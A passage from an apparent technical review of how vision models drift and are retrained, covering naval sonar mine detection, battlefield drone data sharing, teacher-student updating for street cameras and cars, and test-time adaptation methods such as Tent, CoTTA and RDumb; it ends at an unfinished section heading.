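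Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force that used the system, said that the Navy could update its models quickly and remain confident in their performance, but he gave no figures. Fiddler AI reports that its software passed three phases of government acceptance tests, which covered functionality, security and automated deployment. Such tests show that the software runs properly, but it could still deliver a poor model.

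The Navy may have measured accuracy and kept it secret, since a published detection rate would help anyone who lays mines. In its 2023 call for proposals, the Navy warned that later work might become classified and promised to check results against known target positions, so it has the means to measure accuracy. Secrecy would explain the lack of published results, but it gives outsiders no reason to assume that the results were good. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, reviewed DIU as a whole and recommended that the unit set performance goals and metrics and collect the information needed to assess itself.

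The Navy could run a convincing and inexpensive test at an exercise where it knows the position of every practice mine. It could run the old and new models on the same sonar images and compare their detections and false alarms. Publishing only the difference between the models' scores would reveal less than publishing either score.

### What retraining does for sonar in simulation

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that updating can help. In *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (2020), de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues retrained a sonar detector during simulated missions. They generated 160 kinds of seabed and noise, trained the detector on 49 of the easier ones, then sent it on missions of 100 images, about a fifth of which contained an object. An operator labelled each image as it arrived, and after every ten images they retrained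 the detector on a small mix of old and new ones.

The team compared ways of choosing that set. The table gives each method's change in mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, relative to a frozen model. That model scored 81.3 on missions over one kind of seabed and 80.5 on missions over several.

| Images from earlier training | Images from the mission | One seabed | Several seabeds |
|---|---|---|---|
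| None | The latest ten | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| Ten at random | The latest ten | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| The ten most similar | The latest ten | +6.9 | +3.8 |
| The ten most similar | Those with the largest errors | +7.1 | +4.9 |
| The ten most similar | The ten most similar | +6.1 | +5.3 |

"Similar" means similar in texture to the seabed the vehicle has just seen. When the seabed kept changing, training on the latest images alone made the model worse, because the model had adapted to ground the vehicle was already leaving. Adding ten randomly chosen old images to the training set turned a loss of 4.0 points into a gain of 3.6. Some of that gain may come from training on twice as many images. But training without old images helped on a constant seabed and hurt on a varied one, so the variety of the seabed clearly mattered.

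The gains are modest, and the conditions favoured updating. The objects were three simple shapes, the operator never made a mistake, and the easy training seabeds left the model plenty to learn. The team accepted some loss of general ability to fit the model to the current mission, a trade-off the Navy's 2023 request would not allow. A crew could avoid a permanent loss by keeping the original model and discarding the specialised copy after the mission.

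The labelling method is worth copying because the operator looks at every image, so the training set includes objects that the model missed. If sailors reviewed only what the model had marked, the mines it missed would never become training examples, and each updated model would keep missing similar ones. The team estimated that an experienced operator needs about ten seconds per image, or between 8 and 35 minutes for a mission of 50 to 200 images. Where missions are too long for full review, sailors could check a random sample of the unmarked images.

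Guerneve and colleagues later found a way to estimate accuracy on a new seabed without labels. Their software inserts simulated objects into the sonar image the vehicle has just recorded, runs the ATR model, and counts how many it finds. Repeating this with objects in different places gives a map of the detection rate. The process takes between half a second and a minute per section of sonar image, which is fast enough to run on board. The vehicle can then go back over the areas where the rate was low.

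This could also be a better trigger for updates than a monitor that only detects changes in the images, because it measures whether the model still finds objects. However, the developers can insert only objects for which they have a 3D model, so an unknown type of mine would not affect the score. The map will also be too optimistic if simulated objects are easier to find than real ones.

Unlabelled sonar images are also useful for training. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) describes a network pretrained on 1,170 of them that matched or beat DINOv3, a much larger general-purpose vision model, at sorting small image patches into mine-like objects and others. The same pretraining sometimes worsened the performance of networks that were already strong.

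### What a delay costs

A simple model shows when a cut from six months to six days would matter. Suppose that a model's accuracy falls by a points for every day that passes after its newest training data was collected. Let L be the update delay and T the update interval, both in days. A new model's data is already L days old when the model goes into use, and L + T days old when the next one replaces it. The average age is halfway between, so

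average loss = a(L + T/2)

If a is 0.1 points per day and the model is updated every ten days, a delay of 180 days gives an average loss of 0.1 × (180 + 5) = 18.5 points. A delay of six days gives an average loss of 0.1 × (6 + 5) = 1.1 points.

Updating every ten days with a 180-day delay means preparing 18 updates at once, which few organisations could manage. If a team starts each update only when the previous one is in use, the interval T equals the delay L, and the average loss is 1.5 × a × L. This loss is 27 points for a 180-day delay and 0.9 points for a six-day delay. A long delay usually means a long interval too, and the losses from the two add together.

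More frequent updates also cost more. Let c be the cost of one update, in the same units as the loss, so that c = 5 means an update costs as much as losing five points of accuracy for a day. The total daily cost is then

aL + aT/2 + c/T

The second term grows with the interval and the third shrinks. Their sum is smallest when a/2 = c/T², which gives

T = √(2c/a)

With c = 5 and a = 0.1, the best interval is √100, or ten days. If accuracy fell four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long. Errors in the estimate do little harm. Updating every five or twenty days raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.25 points a day, not counting the loss from the delay. The delay L does not appear in the formula for T, so an organisation with slow updates gains nothing by spacing them further apart and has to shorten the delay itself.

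The formula assumes a steady decline, which cannot hold for long. At 18 months, Domino's longest figure for the old process, it gives a loss of more than 50 points, but most models would stop declining before then. The formula ignores that past conditions can return, and it assumes that every update restores full accuracy, which was not true of the wildlife cameras. A faster pipeline also delivers bad models faster, which is one reason the Pentagon has rules on retesting.

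Mine-hunting vehicles more often meet a sudden change, when the Navy sends them to another sea. Suppose performance drops 20 points on arrival, the mission lasts 30 days, and the team starts an update immediately. If the update takes six days, the average loss over the mission is 4 points. If it takes 180 days, the mission ends long before the update is ready, and the loss stays at 20 points throughout. A faster update therefore helps even without a steady decline, but how much it helps depends on the assumed 20-point drop.

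In both cases, the gain from faster updates is the number of days saved multiplied by the accuracy lost per day. AMMO's public record gives only the number of days, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the faster updates saved 17 points of accuracy or almost none.

### Opponents who change on purpose

In *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025), Thomas Robinson of Domino Data Lab described the company's aim as improving AI "faster than adversaries can adapt". The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how fast adversaries adapt. C-UAS Hub, a website about defences against drones, reports that drone designs at the front change about every six weeks.

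If a detector had to learn each new design, a six-day delay and a ten-day interval between updates would leave it without the current design for about 11 of every 42 days. With a 180-day delay, it would always be at least four designs behind. Many design changes affect a drone's radio or range and hardly alter how it looks, so a detector would not need to learn every one. But these estimates leave out the time a team needs to gather enough training images of a new design.

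The rate of drift also depends on how well the model works. An effective detector gives the opponent a reason to adapt, so the detector's accuracy in the first week after an update is a poor forecast of its accuracy in the following month. Old designs may return once the opponent believes that the model can no longer recognize them, which makes replay as useful here as it is for seasonal drift. An opponent who knows that the model is trained on recent images can also try to mislead it through those images. People therefore need to check the new labels, and every version needs to pass a fixed set of older test images kept separate from the field data.

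An opponent can also cause concept shift. If both armies use the same type of vehicle, or a civilian vehicle enters military service, the correct label for the same picture can change, and a person has to supply the new label using information from outside the picture.

### Shared, synthetic and federated data

No single armed force encounters every condition, so governments have begun to share images. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported in March that Ukraine would let its allies train drone software on its data. Britain signed an AI agreement with Ukraine on 24 August, and Janes (2026) reports that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification. On 25 September the British defence ministry announced that it would invite up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's platform, Avengers AI Labs.

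*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a platform that holds more than five million labelled frames, most of them from Ukraine's battle-management system. Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay to protect people who are still fighting. Companies work inside a secure environment and cannot download the data set.

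The release delay adds directly to L. At 0.1 points a day, a month's delay would lose three points. If designs change every six weeks, it would also use up most of the period in which the newest images are useful. Ukraine has good reason to accept that loss. For a British company, the delay makes the platform better for building a strong general model than for keeping one current.

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so five million frames contain less variety than five million separate photographs would. The images also come from one war, with its own landscape, seasons and cameras. Covariate shift may still affect a British model trained on them if it is used elsewhere, so its developers need test images from wherever they plan to use it.

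Synthetic (computer-generated) images can provide training data before any real images exist. A developer with a 3D model of an object can place it on any background, at any angle, and label the images automatically and without errors. *Terrain characterisation* uses this approach for sonar, with an extra network that makes the simulated echoes look more like real ones, and *Syn2Real Domain Generalization for Underwater Mine-like Object Detection Using Side-Scan Sonar* (2024) addresses the step from synthetic training to real images. That step is a covariate shift, which the developer introduces by training on synthetic images. Synthetic images can also show only what is already known, so they help more with a known object in a new place than with a new object.

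A third option is federated training, in which the images stay where they are. Each unit trains its own copy of the model on its own images and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result for another round:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights from unit k, n_k is the number of images it trained on, and n is the total for all units. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering learning from the battlefield in real time. Federated training suits that aim because new images can contribute to training without first being cleared for release.

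Averaging the units' weights can dilute the most valuable update. If one unit trained on 9,000 images of familiar objects and another on 1,000 images of a new one, the second unit's weights make up only a tenth of the average. A developer can raise that proportion, but only after learning that the second unit has seen something new, which is harder when nobody is allowed to look at its images. Weights can also reveal something about the images used to train them, so an ally worried about secrecy may not want to share weights either.

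Federated training needs radio capacity too. If ten units train a 10 MB model, the size of SpIRIT's cloud detector, they send 100 MB to the server and receive 100 MB back in each round, and training usually takes many rounds.

### When the connection fails

Drones in a war often cannot rely on a communications link because the enemy jams it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that a model must be small enough to run on the drone to work without a connection. It estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, and that current models are still brittle in unpredictable conditions. It recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of human pilots and test whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making.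 The British ministry's invitation also asks for technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail.

A lost connection is a limited obstacle to updating. A small drone flies for only minutes or hours, so a steady decline of 0.1 points a day is negligible during a flight. The model's age at take-off matters more, and the crew can install a new model between flights. An underwater vehicle stays out longer, but its crew can update the model when it surfaces.

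The greater harm is to data collection. A drone that loses its link and does not return takes its images with it, and those images may show the conditions the model handles worst. The training set then comes mostly from flights that went well, much as a set of reviewed sonar images leaves out the mines the model missed. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) describes a project by the unit on the related problem of sharing data among unmanned vessels with poor connections.

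Lack of access to the weights can limit updating as much as the radio link does. GovAI points out that the leading American AI companies keep their weights private, so drone developers cannot fine-tune those models on military images. They can fine-tune models with published weights, but the best of these come from China. GovAI suggests that American companies consider building models for military buyers that run on small computers. Unless they do, an American drone developer who needs to retrain often will have to choose between a weaker domestic model and a Chinese one.

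## City cameras and cars: small models retrained by larger ones

A street camera or a car usually has a data connection, and often a powerful computer within reach, so engineers can replace its model within minutes instead of the six months the US Navy once needed. Nobody can label new images by hand at that speed. Researchers therefore leave the labelling to a teacher model, in a loop that runs without people:

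1. A small model, the student, analyses the live video on the device or on a computer nearby.
2. The device passes a sample of its frames to the computer that holds the teacher.
3. The teacher analyses those frames, and its answers become the labels.
4. The computer fine-tunes a copy of the student on the labelled frames.
5. The device switches to the new weights, and the loop starts again.

The teacher is too slow to do the whole job. In *AdaptAV*, Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues (2026) timed both models on the kind of computer they put in a vehicle. The teacher needed about 130 milliseconds per frame and the student about 5. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one.

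### Why small models need more updates

A network with few weights can fit only a limited range of scenes well. Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Ekya*, tested this on dashboard-camera video from one city in Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. They cut the video into ten windows of 200 seconds and scored a slimmed-down ResNet18, a small image classifier, on the last five. The classifier did poorly when trained on other cities and better when trained once on the first five windows. Retraining it in every window on the newest frames worked best, by up to 22%.

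The video contained both label shift and covariate shift. Bicycles were fairly common in the first five windows and almost vanished in the sixth and seventh. Pedestrians wore different clothes and appeared at different angles.

The team also trained ResNet101, a much larger network in the same family, on the first five windows and then froze it. It did about as well as the ResNet18 that kept retraining, but was 13 times slower. The early windows therefore held enough information to handle the later ones, but ResNet18 had too few weights to use it. Frequent updating is partly a substitute for a larger model, so the case for it weakens as the models that fit on a device improve.

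### Retraining and live analysis on one processor

Microsoft's *Don’t let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models* gives bandwidth costs and privacy as reasons not to send video to a distant data centre for retraining. The transfers can also take too long. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated that eight cameras sharing a 4G connection would need 432 seconds to upload a tenth of their video and download eight new models. The retraining window in their example was 400 seconds, so each update would arrive late even if training took no time.

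Ekya runs both the live models and their retraining on a server near the cameras. The two jobs share the same graphics processors (GPUs), so retraining takes GPU time from the live models, which then have to skip frames.

Suppose a window lasts 200 seconds and a model left alone scores 65%. Retraining lowers the score to 55% while it runs and raises it to 80% afterwards. If retraining takes t seconds, then

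average score = (55t + 80(200 − t)) / 200

| Retraining time | Average over the window |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 50 seconds | 73.75% |
| 100 seconds | 67.5% |
| 120 seconds | 65% |
| 150 seconds | 61.25% |

Each second of retraining loses 10 points compared with leaving the model alone, and each second afterwards gains 15. Retraining therefore helps only if it takes less than 15/25 of the window, or 120 seconds. If it takes 150 seconds, the result is a net loss, even though the new model is much better than the old one.

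The most accurate new model is not always the best choice either. A lighter training run that reached only 76% but finished in 40 seconds would give a higher average (71.8%) than a 100-second run that reached 80%. The calculation also leaves out any benefit an update has after the window ends. If the street changed so slowly that the new model kept its 80% for another 200 seconds, even the 150-second run would average 70.6% over the full 400 seconds.

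Ekya makes this calculation for every camera at the start of each window. It first divides the GPUs equally among all the live and retraining jobs. Then it moves a tenth of a GPU at a time from one job to another, and keeps a move only if it raises the expected average score. It also chooses how to retrain, for example how many layers to change and how many frames to use. These choices matter because two settings that both reached about 76% differed sixfold in GPU time.

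Ekya predicts the result of each setting by training briefly on 5% to 10% of the new frames and extrapolating. The median error of these predictions was 5.8%. If Ekya predicts no gain from any setting, it leaves the model unchanged.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Ekya on dashboard video from Cityscapes, driverless-car video from Waymo Open, and 24-hour recordings from a building and five road junctions. A larger network supplied the labels. The baselines also retrained in every window, but with a fixed recipe and a fixed split of the GPU. Ekya's accuracy was up to 29% higher with one GPU and up to 23% higher with two. With ten video streams, it did better on four GPUs than the baselines did on 16.

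The 29% figure reflects the value of good scheduling, because the baselines were also updating. The 22% from the single-city test is a better guide to the value of updating. The dashboard collections lacked continuous timestamps, so the team joined images from the same camera into long streams, and some changes between windows may be more abrupt than on a real drive.

Later systems reduce the resources needed for retraining in other ways. *ECCO* (2025) retrains one model for a group of cameras that see similar changes, which saves computing and uploads. *DaCapo* (2024) runs labelling, retraining and live analysis on a single autonomous machine. *EdgeMA* (2023) also retrains on the device, and detected label shift is one of its triggers.

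Reusing old models is another possible saving, as it was for the wildlife cameras. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by choosing, for each window, the stored model whose training images had the mix of classes closest to that window's. This averaged 72% accuracy, against 78% for Ekya, because streets with the same mix of cars and people can still look very different. A later system, RECL, instead uses old models as starting points for retraining.

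### Adaptive Model Streaming and overfitting to the last few minutes

A phone or small drone may have no server nearby. In *Real-Time Video Inference on Edge Devices via Adaptive Model Streaming*, Khani, Hamadanian and colleagues (2020) ran a small student model on a Samsung phone and a larger teacher model on a remote server. The student labelled every pixel by category, such as road, person or car, at 30 frames a second, and the server sent it an update about every ten seconds.

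Sending every weight that often would take 3.3 megabits a second. The server therefore trains and sends only 5% of them, choosing those that changed most in the previous round. This cut the download to about 0.2 megabits a second and lowered accuracy by 0.73 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing the 5% from the last layers alone, a shortcut similar to the one SpIRIT's team used on their satellite, lowered accuracy by about nine points.

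The team compared three policies on four sets of video. The scores below measure the overlap between the areas that the student and the teacher mark for each class.

| Video | Never updated | Updated once, on the first minute | Updated continually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 63.7 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| Long mixed videos | 59.3 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| A2D2 driving | 62.1 | 50.8 | 69.3 |
| Cityscapes driving | 73.1 | 63.9 | 75.7 |

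On both driving datasets, updating the model once made it about ten points worse than not updating it at all, because it overfitted to the first minute and the car then drove into different surroundings. One update was enough when the scene hardly changed. On a filmed interview, the score rose from 71.9 to 87.4 after one update, and continual updating added only 0.4 points.

Continual updating can also overfit. An earlier method, Just-In-Time, trains the student on the latest frame until the student agrees closely enough with the teacher. Khani and colleagues instead train on a random mix of frames from the last four minutes. When they set Just-In-Time to reach roughly the same accuracy, it needed about 16 times as much download capacity, because a model fitted to one frame goes out of date almost immediately. Just-In-Time beat the never-updated model on 82% of frames, compared with 93% for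 the four-minute mix.

Khani and colleagues expect a smaller student network to do better with a shorter span of video and more frequent updates, since it can't fit four minutes of varied streets.

### AdaptAV: a car that learns from a model in the cloud

AdaptAV applies the loop to a vehicle and uses a commercial cloud service for the heavy computation. The student is SSD-MobileNet, a detector with 3.2 million weights, and the teacher, which Zhu and colleagues call the oracle, is Faster R-CNN, with 41 million. After training on the same 35,712 Waymo images, the teacher had a mean average precision of 0.52 and the student 0.23. The gap was widest for traffic signs, where the teacher scored 0.48 and the student 0.09.

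**Upload.** A single Full HD camera produces about 1.4 gigabits of raw images a second, far more than a mobile connection can carry, so the vehicle compresses the frames into H.264 video. This shrank 200 Waymo recordings from 286 GB to 4.2 GB. Those recordings cover about 66 minutes at ten frames a second, which means the compressed video still needs about 8.5 megabits a second. The 4G uplink in Bhardwaj and colleagues' example carried 5.1 megabits a second, and a car on such a link would fall steadily behind.

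Khani and colleagues' method needs at most 0.3 megabits a second because the phone sends no more than one frame a second. AdaptAV uploads every frame and discards some later, because two of its methods for choosing frames depend on the teacher's output. Khani's server sets the sampling rate from the teacher's labels, although Zhu and colleagues object that the method chooses frames using the small model's unreliable results. A car could therefore probably get most of the benefit with a much smaller upload.

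**Frame sampling.** An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. Training on all of them takes longer and makes the student memorise particular scenes. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways to choose:

- Periodic sampling keeps one frame in every n.
- Density-based sampling keeps the frame in each period where the teacher finds the most objects.
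- Event-based sampling follows each object from frame to frame and keeps a frame when an object appears or disappears.

Event-based sampling gave the lowest error overall, and periodic sampling gave the highest. Periodic and density-based sampling take exactly one frame per period, even when the car is waiting at a red light or a busy junction offers several useful frames. In one quiet stretch, density-based sampling kept three similar frames, while event-based sampling kept only the one in which a blue car first appeared. However, event-based sampling depends on the teacher detecting new objects, so it can't select a frame for a pedestrian the teacher missed.

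To redeploy, the vehicle loads the new model beside the old one and runs both during the changeover, so it never has to drive without a detector. This raised the time per frame from 4.7 to about 5.0 milliseconds.

The main test used BDD100K, a collection of American driving video that neither model had seen. The team split its training images into four windows, each with about 9,000 frames, or half an hour of driving, and retrained the student on each window in turn. The student's average precision for cars rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%.

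The starting score of 0.6% is strange, because the same student had scored 49% for cars on Waymo images, and a change of city and camera rarely makes a detector miss almost every car. A mismatch in image size or processing could have contributed, but Zhu and colleagues don't investigate the cause. One pass through the new images recovered much of the loss, so the result is more like the repair of the WorldFloods satellite model, which adapted once to an unfamiliar camera, than like protection against gradual drift. The student's error kept falling over the four windows, but it had also trained on more images by the later ones. Comparing it with a student frozen after the first window would show what the later updates added.

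Ten passes of training took 178 seconds in the cloud and 422 seconds on a laboratory workstation. The team also ran the loop on a small driverless shuttle, which recorded about 14,000 frames at 15 a second over four windows of just under four minutes each. They kept one frame in five, leaving about 700 per window, which the cloud teacher could label in about 20 seconds at 28 milliseconds per frame.

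If the 178 seconds applies to windows of that size, labelling and training take about 200 seconds, not counting the time to send data. The newest images used to train the current model would then be three to seven minutes old. A car at 50 km/h covers roughly three to six kilometres in that time. The update helps if the next district looks like the last one, but it could reduce accuracy when the car enters a tunnel.

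For the shuttle, Zhu and colleagues report only that the error on held-out images fell from window to window. They give no detection rates and no comparison with a shuttle that kept its original model, so the trial shows that the loop can be built and run but not how much it improves detection.

### Teacher errors copied into the student

The teacher's mistakes become wrong labels. If it misses a cyclist, training pushes the student to treat that part of the image as background, even if the student had detected the cyclist before. AdaptAV's teacher had an average precision of only 0.41 for bicycles and 0.45 for people on images from the dataset it had trained on. Conditions that make the student less accurate, such as heavy rain at night, may also make the teacher less accurate, so its labels can be least reliable in the conditions where the student most needs retraining.

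The usual way of scoring these systems can hide such errors. Ekya and Adaptive Model Streaming both count the student as right when it agrees with the teacher. Ekya's teacher was right about 87% of the time on the Cityscapes data. Suppose a student agrees with that teacher on 80% of objects. In the best case, the student is right wherever the two disagree because the teacher is wrong, and its true accuracy is 93%. In the worst case it has copied every one of the teacher's errors, and its accuracy is

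80% − 13% = 67%

Retraining on the larger model's answers pushes the small model towards repeating the larger model's mistakes, and a score that measures agreement between the two would not show this. A few hundred frames labelled by people and kept out of training would be enough to check whether real accuracy rises along with agreement.

### New data that made a model worse

Correct labels don't guarantee a good update either. In *Data Quality Aware Approaches for Addressing Model Drift of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Mirza, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline one kind of object, then added images from other collections. They tested every version on the same 300 images, 100 from each collection, and scored it by the Dice coefficient, which ranges from 0 when the predicted and true outlines don't overlap to 1 when they match perfectly.

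| Training images | Dice |
|---|---|
| 800 from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes | 0.514 |
| The same, plus 1,100 new images from Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC | 0.405 |
| The same, plus the new images with good quality scores | 0.437 |
| The same, plus 550 new images chosen by the old model's features | 0.463 |

The update more than doubled the training data and lowered the score by a fifth, mainly because the network began to mark objects that weren't there. The test included the same kinds of images as the new data, so the drop can't be due to unfamiliar test scenes.

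Differences in what the pictures show, or in how people drew the outlines, are a more likely cause of the drop in score than poor image quality. Mirza and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy data, but when they ran an automatic measure of blur and distortion, it rated the images in all three collections as good. Most of the drop came from the 300 PASCAL VOC images. Adding only those to ADE20K cut the score to 0.389, while adding only the 800 Cityscapes images left it at 0.493.

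Poor image quality also does harm. In a separate experiment, Dice fell from 0.405 to 0.369 when the team replaced about a third of the clean training images with blurred ones. For a street camera, this suggests discarding frames taken through a wet or dirty lens. If the lens will stay dirty, however, the model has to learn from those frames because later ones will look the same.

Choosing images by the old model's features recovered about half the loss, but the result is probably too favourable because the team built the selection rule from the old model's successes and failures on the test images, then scored the new model on those same images. The rule also keeps images that the old model would probably handle well. Under drift, the model needs those images least, so a strict filter would exclude images of the new conditions along with the bad data.

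In these experiments, the model that was never updated scored better than every updated version. A side-by-side test of the old and new models, like the one SpIRIT's team ran in orbit, would catch such a loss. AdaptAV could easily do this, since its vehicle can already run both models at once, but Zhu and colleagues describe no such test before the switch.

### Would a better frozen model do?

*DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Ekya and three later retraining systems with DINOv3-S, a model of 21 million weights that stayed frozen in use. Its makers had distilled it from a network of 7 billion weights, using about 1.7 billion images. That distillation happened once, before deployment, on a scale that no roadside server could match.

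The test used four collections of driving video, cut into single objects that each model sorted into six classes. The systems used the first half of each video stream for preparation and the second half for testing. All the systems ran on one GPU with one to eight streams. The frozen model averaged 88.8% accuracy regardless of the number of streams. The retraining systems lost accuracy as streams were added, because less GPU time remained for retraining. The frozen model beat them by up to 16% and used 47% to 89% less GPU time.

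This is strong evidence against the 2022 recipe, but not against updating in general. The retraining systems used ResNet18 as the student, so the comparison changed both the network and the update policy. Ryu and colleagues did not test a DINOv3-S that keeps learning from a teacher. A large pretrained model can still benefit from careful updates, as the one on the wildlife cameras did at most sites.

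The frozen model was also much weaker on trucks than its 88.8% average suggests. It recognised 98.4% of cars but only 53.8% of trucks, and it labelled 41% of the trucks as cars. A driving system that makes this mistake may misjudge the truck's size and stopping distance. The teacher-student loop is poorly suited to fixing this because a few minutes of street video may contain hardly any trucks.

Ryu and colleagues instead train small correction modules before deployment, using public images with plenty of examples of the rare classes. When the frozen model labels an object a car but is uncertain, the system passes the features the model has already computed to the module for that kind of confusion. This raised accuracy on trucks from 53.8% to 71.5%, and two slower checks added another point. Accuracy on cars fell by 0.8 points. The modules don't change in use either, so engineers have to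 train new ones to correct any kind of confusion that was absent from the public images.

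## Robots that adapt without labels

A car or a street camera can usually send its images to a larger model for labelling, but a robot in a basement or a mine may have no connection, and its own computer may have no room for a larger model. Test-time adaptation needs neither a connection nor a larger model. It learns from the images the robot is already processing, which cuts the update delay to seconds. However, nothing outside the model shows whether an adjustment was right.

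### Tent: confidence in place of labels

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the model's own confidence as a substitute for labels. After each batch of images, Tent changes the model slightly to lower the entropy of its answers, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an entropy of 0.61, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. The team had found that confident answers were right more often, and that heavier damage to the images raised both entropy and error.

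Tent adjusts less than 1% of the weights, all of them in the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. For each feature x, such a layer computes x̄ = (x − μ)/σ and outputs γx̄ + β, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation and γ and β are learned weights. A frozen network keeps the μ and σ computed from its training images. Tent recomputes them from every new batch, so if fog makes all the images paler, subtracting the batch's mean removes part of the change. It then adjusts γ and β by one step to lower the entropy of the network's predictions.

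The main test used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise. Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ alone. Models made more robust during training had errors of 47.4% or higher.

Tent failed where the model was mostly wrong to begin with. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. The algebra shows why. Take two classes, a raw score z and p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The slope of the entropy is then

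dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy pushes a positive logit z up and a negative one down. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so each step strengthens whichever answer the model already gives. Entropy reaches its minimum of zero even if the model gives every image the same answer with complete confidence. Training on batches of varied images helps prevent this, but a robot that spends an hour in one corridor doesn't see varied images.

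### CoTTA: a slowly averaged copy

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, wanted a method for surroundings that keep changing, such as a car's drive from sun into rain. Their method, CoTTA, runs two copies of the same network as student and teacher. This teacher is no larger than the student, unlike the ones that label street video. Its advantage is that its weights θ′ are a slow average of the student's weights θ, and averaged weights often make fewer mistakes than the latest ones:

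θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With the usual α of 0.999, each step moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities q_c with its own p_c by lowering

L = −Σ_c q_c log p_c

CoTTA has two more safeguards. If the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher labels several altered versions of the image and averages the predictions. Each step also resets a small random share of the student's weights to their original values. At a share of 0.1%, each weight is reset about once every thousand steps.

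### Collapse over a long run, and RDumb

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods over much longer runs. They count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model left frozen. Their test runs for 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual one. Each image has two kinds of damage, and across the sequence one fades as the other grows, as when fog gives way to rain. Because they chose combinations on which a frozen ResNet-50 scored about the same throughout, a steady decline must come from the adaptation and not from harder images.

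The table gives average accuracy in percent for ResNet-50, with the long test at medium difficulty.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Recomputing μ and σ only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA, which skips doubtful or repetitive images | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA, which is ETA plus a penalty for leaving the original weights | 41.8 | 35.4 |
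| RDumb, which is ETA plus regular resets | 46.5 | 38.9 |

CoTTA and ETA looked safe on the shorter test but collapsed on the longer one. Of the methods that came before RDumb, only EATA and simply recomputing μ and σ continued to outperform the frozen model. Recomputing can't accumulate errors because it starts over with each batch. On ViT-B/16, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5%, below the frozen model's 42.0%.

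RDumb restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps and changes nothing else about ETA, so the resets account for the whole difference between ETA's 1.1% accuracy and RDumb's 38.9%. They work because adaptation is fast and decay is slow. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so each reset causes only a short stretch of poor answers. The exact interval matters little: any value from 500 to 2,000 steps scored within 0.7 points of the best on the team's tuning data. With batches of 64 images and a camera that takes ten a second, 1,000 steps last about an hour and three quarters.

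Press and colleagues found no early warning sign that could replace a fixed schedule for resetting the model. The weights grow steadily during entropy training, but they explode only after accuracy has collapsed.

### What a fixed teacher changes

Three years later, in September 2026, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explained why CoTTA's averaging delays collapse without preventing it. Written out over n steps, the teacher's weights are

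θ′_n = αⁿθ_0 + (1 − α) Σ_i αⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_i

where θ_0 stands for the original weights and θ_i for the student's weights at step i. With α = 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students. Their errors enter its labels, the labels make the next student worse, and the loop feeds itself.

Setting α to 1 breaks the loop because the teacher then never changes. It still makes mistakes, but they don't grow. The student can learn from it because the two networks see differently altered versions of each image. Sójka and colleagues trained students with CoTTA's loss and no other safeguard on 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C. Mean accuracy was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. Over a single pass, the difference between the two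 teachers was much smaller, at 27.3% and 28.8%.

Fixing the teacher can also make a working method worse. The full version of CoTTA reached 52.8% on the same 20 repetitions, but only 35.4% with a fixed teacher. The fixed-teacher methods also did not clearly beat RDumb, which is simpler. Averaged over five long tests with batches of 64 images, RDumb scored 53.3%, the highest of any method, and the best fixed-teacher method scored 50.4%. Three of the four fixed-teacher methods did slightly worse than recomputing μ and σ alone. With batches of ten, RDumb scored 46.2% and the best fixed-teacher method scored 48.8%. Small batches matter to a robot because one that processes four images a second needs 16 seconds to collect 64.

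*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists further refinements, including a teacher that filters out unreliable images before learning from them. Most of the evidence for this family of methods comes from artificially damaged photographs shown in random order. When Sójka and colleagues sorted the images by class, which is closer to what a robot sees as it crosses a room, the fixed-teacher methods also lost accuracy, though less than the original methods.

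### Choosing among stored adapters

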